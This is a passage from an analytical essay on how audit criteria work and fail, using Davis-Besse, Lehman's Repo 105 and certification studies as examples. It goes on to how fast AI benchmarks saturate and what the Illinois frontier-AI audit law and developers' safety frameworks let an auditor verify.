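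An auditor could easily have compared the work order with the tape. It was much harder to tell whether the plant was meeting the zero limit while it was running, because nobody could see the nozzles. The company and the NRC could both check total leakage against the 1-gallon limit, and they took reassurance from the result even though the stricter zero limit was the one that mattered.

Other requirements did not fill the gap. ASME's inspection rules let staff look for leaks without removing the insulation over the head. The NRC's procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes was optional. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC and the industry as well as the plant.

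### Fifty billion dollars at the end of the quarter

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, used Repo 105 transactions to make its debts look smaller on reporting dates. In an ordinary repo, or repurchase agreement, a bank sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is effectively a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Institutional Investor's *Anton Valukas* quotes the bankruptcy examiner's explanation that in a Repo 105, Lehman did the same thing with securities worth at least 105 per cent of the cash it received, but accounted for it as a sale.

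The extra 5 per cent mattered because, under the accounting rule, a bank kept control of the securities only if, among other things, it had enough cash in hand to buy replacements if the other party failed to return them. With $100 in cash for $105 of securities, Lehman could argue that it did not have enough and so had given up control.

For example, a bank has $1,000 of assets, $950 of debt and $50 of its owners' money, so its leverage (assets divided by owners' money) is 20. It hands over $105 of securities for $100 in cash and uses the cash to repay other debts.

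| | Ordinary repo | Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1,000 | $900 (the securities leave, and a $5 claim to the excess stays) |
| Debt | $950 (repo debt replaces the debt repaid) | $850 |
| Leverage | 20 | 18 |

A few days after the reporting date, the bank borrows again, buys back the securities, and returns to a leverage of 20.

Lehman moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet in this way at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. Valukas (2010) calculated in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that this cut its reported net leverage for the second quarter from 13.9 to 12.1. According to HousingWire's *Examiner finds Repo 105 helped disguise Lehmans ailing health*, the practice began in 2001 and grew sharply in late 2007. When a senior executive was asked in April 2008 whether he knew about the practice, he replied by email that it was "another drug we r on".

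The transactions may not have complied with the rules. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* reports that Lehman could not find an American law firm to confirm that they were true sales, so it relied on an opinion that the London firm Linklaters had written for Lehman's European business. The auditor, Ernst & Young, denied wrongdoing, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Valukas thought there was a case against Lehman's executives whether or not the treatment met the accounting rule, because the bank had hidden what it was doing from investors. Repo 105 made the bank look better able to survive the losses on mortgages and other risky debt that brought it down, though it did not cause those losses.

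### When following the rules is not a complete defence

An American appeals court had already considered a similar defence in *United States v. Simon* (1969). Harold Roth, the president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, had been taking the company's money through an affiliate, Valley, which borrowed from Continental and lent to him. By the time of the 1962 accounts, Valley owed Continental about $3.5 million and could not repay it, because Roth could not repay Valley. Most of the collateral was securities in Continental itself, which would lose value if Continental got into trouble. A footnote to the accounts mentioned the debt and the collateral, but not that the money had gone to Roth or that the collateral was largely Continental's own securities.

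Prosecutors charged three of Continental's auditors with fraud. Eight expert accountants testified for the defence that accepted accounting and auditing standards did not require these disclosures. The trial judge told the jury that the critical question was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. He said that following professional standards could be very persuasive evidence of good faith but was not necessarily conclusive. The jury convicted all three, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

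The appeals court held that accountants could not stay silent about what they knew once they had reason to believe that a company's president was running it largely for his private benefit. This is narrower than a general duty to go beyond the code, and an honest auditor who missed the scheme would have had a much stronger defence. Even so, a criminal conviction looks like punishment under an unwritten rule when eight experts say that the professional followed the standards. President Nixon pardoned the three men in 1972.

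### Michael Power's audit society

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that such failures are part of a wider tendency. During the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can rarely measure good teaching or good care directly, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality and records showing that it operates. Organisations respond by producing the records. In some, a compliance office handles the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which Power called decoupling. In others, the audit changes the work itself, as staff put more effort into what auditors can count. Power also observed that a failure tends to produce calls for more auditing and few questions about what auditing can achieve.

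The quality auditors who declared the reactor head clean fit this account well, as do the American auditors who confirmed that managers had held their monthly review but not that the review could have caught an error.

Critics have doubted how general the tendency is. *In Search of the Audit Society* (Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey, 2000) examined British health care, policing and schools, and questioned whether the many kinds of inspection and performance measurement amounted to a single audit society. Examples of empty audits also show only that auditing can drift towards paperwork. Researchers need to compare outcomes to learn how often it does so, and whether the same organisations would have done better with no audit.

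### Injuries at certified and inspected workplaces

Comparisons of this kind are prone to selection bias. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, and inspectors often go where accidents have already happened, so a simple comparison may make certification look more effective than it is and inspection look harmful.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injury records changed after certification. The workplaces that sought certification tended to be safer already, a selection effect. After certification, they also had about 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses than expected from the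 comparison group. Matching can't rule out other causes of this improvement. For example, if a new safety manager both obtained the certificate and fixed the machines, the estimated effect of certification would include some of the effect of the manager's other work.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could deal with selection better because California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, they compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in hazardous industries with 409 that had been eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections led companies to lose jobs or sales. Because the inspections were random, differences in how careful the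 companies were are unlikely to explain the difference in injuries.

These results are good evidence against the view that checking conformity is only a ritual. But they concern common injuries, and a company can reduce falls and cuts without making a catastrophe less likely. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were under control.

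Certification can also bring benefits on average even if many certified companies don't follow the standard in their daily work. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) reports a survey of Chinese companies certified to ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards. Some used the required procedures every day, while others followed them mainly when an audit was due. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with. Companies were more likely to use the procedures seriously if their customers monitored them and might punish failures. The companies described their own behaviour, so the survey may well have missed some of the worst cases.

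### Four remedies and their limits

Incident reporting can reveal that a criterion measures the wrong thing before an accident does. American reactor operators had reported damage from boric acid for more than 30 years before 2002, and a French plant had found a cracked nozzle in 1991. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC set up an office to study such reports over the long term. It abolished the office in 1999 to save effort and moved its functions elsewhere in the agency. The NRC task force found that the agency's reviews no longer generally looked for trends in failures. Too few people were responsible for comparing operators' reports.

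Regulators can also tighten a limit once they know it is too loose. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page records that senior managers endorsed all but two. The task force proposed that inspectors respond to rising leakage even when the total is below the limit. If a plant normally loses 0.05 gallons a minute, a rise to 0.2 is well within a limit of 1 but four times the usual rate. Such a rule would probably have drawn attention to Davis-Besse in late 1998, when leakage rose about tenfold in four months. The task force also proposed considering instruments that detect leaks much smaller than 1 gallon a minute. However, more sensitive rules produce more false alarms, and shutting down a reactor has its own risks.

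In 2011, after Lehman's collapse, the FASB removed from its accounting rule the test of whether the seller had enough cash to buy replacement securities, so firms could no longer account for a loan as a sale by providing an extra 5 per cent of collateral.

Revising a rule closes only the gap that somebody has already exploited. An overriding duty, such as the duty to present accounts fairly, also covers arrangements that no drafter foresaw. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify that their financial reports fairly present the company's condition, and the SEC has said that this means more than following GAAP. The duty is too vague to replace detailed criteria, but it lets a court or regulator act against a company that has followed every rule and still misled readers of its reports.

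Unannounced tests make it harder to stage good conduct for the reviewer. The factory owner can't rent a better pump for the test if the insurer arrives without warning. Requiring a bank to publish its average daily debt would have a similar effect, because the bank would gain little from shrinking its balance sheet for a few days each quarter.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a related approach with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise repeat measurements.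 Auditors in that group were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect of the repeat measurements alone is unknown. The legal limits were the same for both groups, and the false reports fell because the auditors had less to gain from making them.

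## How long codification takes

Surprise tests and overriding duties can improve an existing code, but most of the fields described so far took decades to produce one.

| Field | First serious demand | First usable standard | First mature or consolidated standard | Years from demand to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 1933: federal law requires certified accounts | 1939: first bulletin | 1953: first codification of the bulletins | 6 and 20 |
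| Auditing | 1933: the same law requires an independent accountant to certify them | 1939: rules on stock and receivables | Late 1940s: ten general standards | 6 and about 15 |
| Boilers | 1866: an insurer starts inspecting boilers | 1907: Massachusetts rules | 1915: ASME code | 41 and 49 |
| Nuclear operating limits | 1954: law makes them part of every licence | 1968: federal rule on their content | 1992: improved standard specifications | 14 and 38 |
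| Internal control | 1977: law requires adequate controls | 1992: COSO framework | 2007: the auditing standard still in force | 15 and 30 |
| Sustainability | 1983: first ESG rating agency | 2000: first Global Reporting Initiative guidelines | 2023: first international standards for investors | 17 and 40 |

The median time to a usable standard is about 15 years, and to a mature one 34, counted from when a law, an insurer or a group of buyers first needed agreed criteria. That may be long before the disaster people remember. A standard is usable once a reviewer can apply it to a real case, and mature once a single text or matched set of texts covers most of the field.

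These intervals depend heavily on the dates chosen. Accounting took a century if measured from the complaint of 1909 to the single Codification of 2009. Auditing got its first rules less than six months after the exposure of McKesson & Robbins. Boilers got state rules two years after the Brockton explosion of 1905 and the ASME code ten years after it. The nuclear rule of 1968 listed categories without settling their contents, so a stricter definition of "usable" would move the nuclear date to the standard sets of the 1970s. Calling the sustainability standards of 2023 mature is generous. The six fields are also not a random sample. All of them eventually got a code, and including fields that never did would make codification look slower.

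### What set the pace

Disasters mostly shortened the final stage of codification. Auditors could respond to McKesson within months because many of them already attended stock counts, and Massachusetts could draw on four decades of boiler inspection by insurers. The corporate payments scandals of the 1970s led to a law on internal control within about four years, but a framework for applying it took another 15.

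The state could speed up codification or stop it. Pressure from the SEC produced the first accounting bulletin within about a year, but the rule on the investment credit failed without the SEC's support. Legal power alone was not enough. Nuclear regulators had it from 1954 but lacked a test for deciding which requirements were important enough to include.

Insurers could set standards only for the boilers they covered, which helps explain why 41 years passed before the first state rules. But boiler engineers could at least learn from frequent explosions. Nuclear engineers had to derive most limits from accidents that had never happened, and AI developers are in a similar position with the catastrophes their safety frameworks address, although smaller incidents can teach them something. It also helped that boiler inspectors had an agreed way to measure a boiler's wall, which ESG raters lacked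 for companies.

The people who know enough to write rules often work for the companies that will have to follow them. This held back accounting rules that would have lowered reported profits, but it helped the boiler code, which manufacturers wanted.

### The stages of an ISO or European standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set these stages and time limits:

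| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start; two-thirds of those voting must agree, and usually at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | National bodies comment, sometimes on several drafts; the chair may skip this stage | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
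| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | They vote on the final text, if the enquiry led to technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

The votes and one round of comments take at least 34 weeks. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and resolving objections. ISO offers committees tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from approval of the proposal. The 36-month track allows about 23 months to prepare the enquiry draft, and the 24-month track allows about 11. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

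Committees spend much of this time reaching consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. A practitioner can presume that criteria developed through this process are suitable. For a subject still under development, a committee can publish an ISO Technical Specification (unrelated to the technical specifications used in nuclear power), which needs only a working draft and an eight-week vote. In their directives, ISO/IEC also tell committees to cancel or convert a project if the market would have adopted something else by the time it finished.

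European harmonised standards take longer because the European Commission must first request them and later cite them in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, from the two bodies that draft most of them, gives these averages for 2024:

- The Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request.
- Drafting took 3.1 years for a standard written in Europe and 4.4 years for one based on ISO or IEC work.
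- Submission and citation took another 1.2 years.

The Commission's evaluation puts the whole process at 6.1 years. CEN and CENELEC published the breakdown after participants in a European Parliament meeting spoke of eight years, and they have an interest in showing how much of the delay is due to the Commission. But the three phases add up to 7.3 years for a standard based on international work, close to the eight years they dispute. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) says even 6.1 years is too long for a fast-moving economy.

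Deadlines alone have not fixed the slow pace of drafting. Under one CEN timetable, a draft goes to its formal vote 23.5 months after registration, well under the average drafting time. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes newer measures, including four-week votes and permission to start drafting while members are still approving the project. These save weeks or months in a process that lasts years. The European standards for AI follow the same route and are behind schedule, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

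### Why payment cards were faster

The payment card industry moved much faster, reaching a common standard five years after Visa first announced a security programme and a permanent standard-setter after seven. Visa announced its programme, for businesses that took card payments online, in 1999 and first applied it in 2001, according to Worldpay, a payments company. Other card companies followed with their own programmes, and O'Reilly's *PCI DSS* describes the burden on merchants of complying with several at once. In December 2004 Visa and MasterCard introduced a joint Data Security Standard. Five card brands then set up a council to manage it and issued version 1.1 in September 2006, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006).

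It could do so partly because it built on earlier work. In The Green Sheet's *GS 10 Years Ago*, a Visa official describes the standard as a reorganisation of the two existing programmes. Few parties had to agree, and the brands could demand compliance from merchants that wanted to take their cards. Fraud losses gave the brands a reason to act, and merchants benefited from having one set of requirements. The council invited wider comment on drafts only after the standard existed.

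Leading AI developers are also few in number, and several already have safety frameworks that a committee could try to merge. But the card brands mainly wrote rules for other companies, whereas AI developers would be writing rules for themselves, and no organization has a card network's power to cut them off.

### How long an AI test stays useful

AI tests have been going out of date faster than any of these bodies normally publishes a standard. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. The best model scored 0.37 per cent at launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, revised the best launch score to 0.5 per cent in April. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised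 the record from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up.

The score also depends heavily on how the test is run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with supporting software that preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier model's threefold gain to two settings. Suppose a company had promised in March to add safeguards once a model scored 80 per cent, which then looked remote. Unless the promise specified the software, two auditors could disagree by September about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

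Publishing a test can also make it less useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on an older Claude model by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. This difference is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove that it happened.

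FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, lasted somewhat longer. QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, the research group behind it, declared it saturated in September 2026, about 14 months after launch. A standard started on launch day under ISO's 18-month track would come out in January 2027, four months after that declaration. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but it can't distinguish between the strongest models or rule out a more dangerous ability above the top of its scale.

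METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks may measure research ability better, but their results depend on the judges' opinions, which makes them less reliable as a criterion. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting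 harder to measure.

In the earlier METR trend, time horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate they would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month project and about 500-fold during a 36-month one. The trend seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore mean anything from about 7 to 37 hours, so a company with a 20-hour threshold could not tell from that measurement whether its model had crossed it.

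The units are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, where data from OpenAI indicate much slower growth than the forecasts. If he is right, standard-setters have more time than the trend implies before AI abilities outgrow their rules, though they would still need to replace tests that models have saturated.

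### Writing early or waiting

Specific tests and thresholds are therefore poorly suited to a standard that takes years to revise. Requirements about how a company makes and records its decisions should last longer, because they don't depend on which test is current. An auditor can check whether a developer kept complete test records (including the software settings), whether the person with authority approved the release, and whether the assessment was finished on time. The auditor can also check whether outside reviewers were independent of the developer and had the access it promised.

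The older codes also have some requirements that last and others that change. American auditors' duties of independence and due care have lasted since the 1940s, while ASME has cut its safety margin more than once. But durable requirements mostly establish whether a firm followed the rules. A developer could keep perfect records of a test that stopped being informative a year ago, so someone also needs the authority to replace the test and a deadline for doing so.

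The best argument for waiting is that an early mistake can be hard to correct. Companies arrange their business around a rule, and those who benefit from it defend it. The FASB took more than ten years to replace its lease tests after the SEC's staff reported that companies were designing leases around them. An early AI standard could likewise commit developers to years of work on a test that measures the wrong thing.

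Waiting has drawbacks too. For 15 years, American companies had a legal duty to maintain adequate controls but no agreed way to judge them. Delay doesn't guarantee better criteria, because some faults appear only in use, as the NRC found with its criteria for nuclear limits.

The case for waiting is fairly strong for test scores but much weaker for records and access. An early mistake there would create some unnecessary paperwork for a developer, while a missing record could leave an auditor unable to check a promise at all. A provisional standard with an expiry date could cover the tests in the meantime, much as ASME's code cases do for new alloys. The developers would know most about what should replace it, but they would also gain the most from an easier test.

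## What AI audit laws and safety frameworks give an auditor to check

Illinois enacted an AI audit law before an AI standard had matured. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, modelled on earlier laws in California and New York, on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Later that month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit. Auditors in Illinois will compare a developer's conduct with the Act and with the developer's own safety framework.

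### An annual audit from 2028

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

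Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on the same day, although other parts of the Act take effect a year earlier. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or later.

The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer "has substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, which covers safety frameworks, public reports on new models and the audits themselves
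- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest

The enacted text of the Illinois Act limits the audit to section 10, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations generally. The limit excludes some of the duties that would be easiest to check. Under section 15, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having enough information to believe that one has happened. An auditor could check this in minutes by comparing the time the developer had that information with the time it reported. The audit will cover incidents only indirectly, because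 section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer responds to them.

### Which auditing standards the Act could mean

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not define this phrase, which could refer to at least three things.

GAAS, the accountants' own auditing standards, requires auditors to be competent, independent and careful. Those duties would transfer easily to an audit of an AI developer, but the duty to state whether the accounts follow GAAP would not.

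The attestation standards, or their international equivalent, fit the work better because they aren't limited to accounts. They would also require the auditor to ask whether the criteria are suitable.

The phrase might also include what experienced AI auditors normally do, but there is little settled practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes an auditing system, describes standards for cooperation between developers and outside assessors as still at an early stage. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When an assessor sees private information, the developer can heavily influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether the results are published.

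Opponents of the bill emphasised this gap. According to the blog anintent, the technology industry group NetChoice testified that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods existed for frontier models. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reported that another industry group, Chamber of Progress, called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

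The objection is too broad, because practitioners have used attestation standards on unfamiliar subjects for decades. An AI auditor therefore has rules for planning the work, gathering evidence and reporting. The auditor still lacks agreed criteria, and the phrase doesn't supply them however it is read.

An auditor who accepts unsuitable criteria because the law requires the engagement is not allowed to claim to have followed the international standards. The auditor would also find it hard to tell Illinois that the audit was consistent with generally accepted standards.

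Auditors usually presume that legislation supplies suitable criteria. This presumption covers the duties in the Act but not the promises a developer wrote for itself.

### What section 10 lets an auditor test

| Duty on a large frontier developer | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new model | Whether the report appeared on time with the required items, such as the model's intended uses | Little |
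| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | When the framework changed and when the justification appeared | Which changes are material |
| Send the state a summary of risk assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Whether the summaries arrived on schedule | Whether the developer's own schedule is reasonable |
| Describe its approach to capability thresholds and safeguards | Whether the framework contains a description | Whether the thresholds are low enough and the safeguards strong enough |
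| Comply with its own framework | Whatever the framework's wording allows | Whatever the wording leaves vague |

The Act requires frameworks to address ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risk, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer can therefore satisfy the duty to describe its thresholds by describing dangerously high ones, and an auditor mainly checks for conformity.

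The Act also doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material." Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year. It publishes one transparency report two days late, and for another model it skips a biological weapons test that its framework required. An auditor who counts duties would find that the developer met nearly all of them, yet the skipped test may matter more than everything it did properly. Without a common unit such as dollars, the auditor would have to explain why one lapse outweighs another. Two auditors who agreed on every fact could easily reach different conclusions about substantial compliance.

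Assessing internal controls poses a similar problem, because the Illinois legislators named no framework for judging them, much as Congress named none in 1977. An auditor can confirm from the company's records that it appointed a senior safety officer. But to judge whether that officer has real authority, the auditor would probably have to look for occasions when the officer objected to something and see what happened next.

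A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. These sums are small for companies of this size, but the penalty still gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will", in the framework that the auditor has to use.

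### Access and independence

The Act gives auditors fairly strong access rights. They are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, developers may make them read sensitive material on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some secrecy is sensible where the material could help somebody steal a model or build a weapon. But a second reviewer uses the audit file to check whether the auditor did the work, and the file would contain little if the auditor could not keep notes.

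In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The state has adopted none of the changes that reduced false reports in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the enacted text, it must also give the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, although Cooley (2026) refers to this copy as the audit report. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

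### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar enough that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Neither California's act nor New York's requires an independent audit.

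Another California measure, SB 813, addresses the missing criteria more directly. It calls for criteria by 1 January 2028 for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would assess AI developers, but it does not require developers to be audited. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day. Even if California meets its deadline, auditors will have to plan their first Illinois engagements without knowing what the criteria contain, and the Illinois act does not require them to use another state's criteria. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state, which might help a developer find a qualified auditor but would not specify what the auditor should check.

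Federal law may eventually replace some of this. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own rules only if the federal audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to undergo an audit.

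### Two documents at one company

An auditor testing a developer's promises must first find out which document contains them. OpenAI's best-known safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. But in May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated that document as its framework under California law. The newer document covers the legal baseline, and the *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

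Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Most outsiders discuss its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it also has a Frontier Compliance Framework that closely follows the language of the California act. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, found that commitments to audit Anthropic's security programme were removed from the policy in 2026. Only a weaker version remained in the compliance document, and Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect that version to the removed commitments.

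If the companies designate the same documents in Illinois, the auditor's compliance finding may not cover their better-known policies. A developer could break a promise in its main safety policy and still receive a favourable report, because the promise was not in the designated documents. It could still be penalised for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

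### Six commitments, sorted

The table sorts commitments by how far an auditor could check them. OpenAI's come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Zhu quotes or describes the others, which come from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Both companies have since published later versions.

| Developer | Commitment | Type | What an auditor would need |
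|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We document a justification" for accepting a model's remaining risk | Checkable as written | The dated document for each released model |
| Anthropic | A report on its models' risks every three to six months | Checkable as written | The publication dates |
| OpenAI | Tests before release, with scores "pre-determined to indicate" a possible threshold | Checkable once OpenAI defines the terms | The list of tests, the scores and proof of when OpenAI set them |
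| Google DeepMind | A threshold at which AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Checkable once Google DeepMind defines the terms | A measure of progress, a baseline period and a multiple |
| OpenAI | A decision that reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | Matter of judgment | Experts who can review the same evidence |
| Anthropic | "A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Matter of judgment | Experts who can assess the argument |

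The commitments an auditor can check as written mostly concern documents and dates. They can confirm that OpenAI wrote a justification, but its existence is weak evidence that it is any good. The date is still worth checking, because a justification written before the release, rather than a month later, is some evidence that the company considered the risk in time.

OpenAI may already have internal definitions for some of the undefined terms. If it has a list of tests and passing scores, an Illinois auditor could see the list and check the results against it, even though the public can't. The auditor could then report whether OpenAI met its own definitions. In most cases, OpenAI could also publish the definitions without revealing anything dangerous. If OpenAI has no such list, that would be an important audit finding.

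On matters of judgment, an auditor can confirm that the right people made a decision and recorded their reasons. Specialists have to assess whether the decision was correct, and they may disagree.

Some sentences in the frameworks are worded so that a developer can't break them. Zhu gives the example of a promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning after experts have tried to defeat the safeguards. In the later version, this was weakened to "may be updated if deemed necessary". A developer that never updates a safety case still complies with the later wording, so an auditor has nothing to test.

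### What outsiders could verify about GPT-6 Astra

For example, OpenAI designated its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in 2026. Critical is the highest capability level in the *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the corresponding level in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, Tier 3, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with tools but no human help. It also reaches Tier 3 if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

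An outsider can confirm that OpenAI made the designation and can read the level's definition, but would find it much harder to confirm that Astra meets it. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong the defences must be. Repeating the assessment would also require the software OpenAI used in its tests and a version of the model without its public safeguards.

The designation is ambiguous for another reason. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had. Under this cautious policy, a label such as Critical may mean either that a model demonstrated an ability or that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, and a reader needs the reasoning behind the label to tell which.

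Outsiders probably have more reason to worry about models that OpenAI does not label Critical. The label brings extra safeguards and delay, so OpenAI has little incentive to apply it carelessly, although it also advertises how capable the model is. Deciding that a model falls just short of Critical saves money and may attract no attention. An auditor with limited time should therefore look closely at these borderline decisions and at who argued for a higher level.

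The most important question is whether the safeguards were enough for release. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". An auditor with the access that Illinois grants could find the written justification, check its date, compare it with the test results and see what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended. But the auditor couldn't look up the acceptable level of risk, because the published commitment gives no figure for it. The Astra decision also came more than a year before the first Illinois audits.

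### Anthropic gives up its unilateral pause

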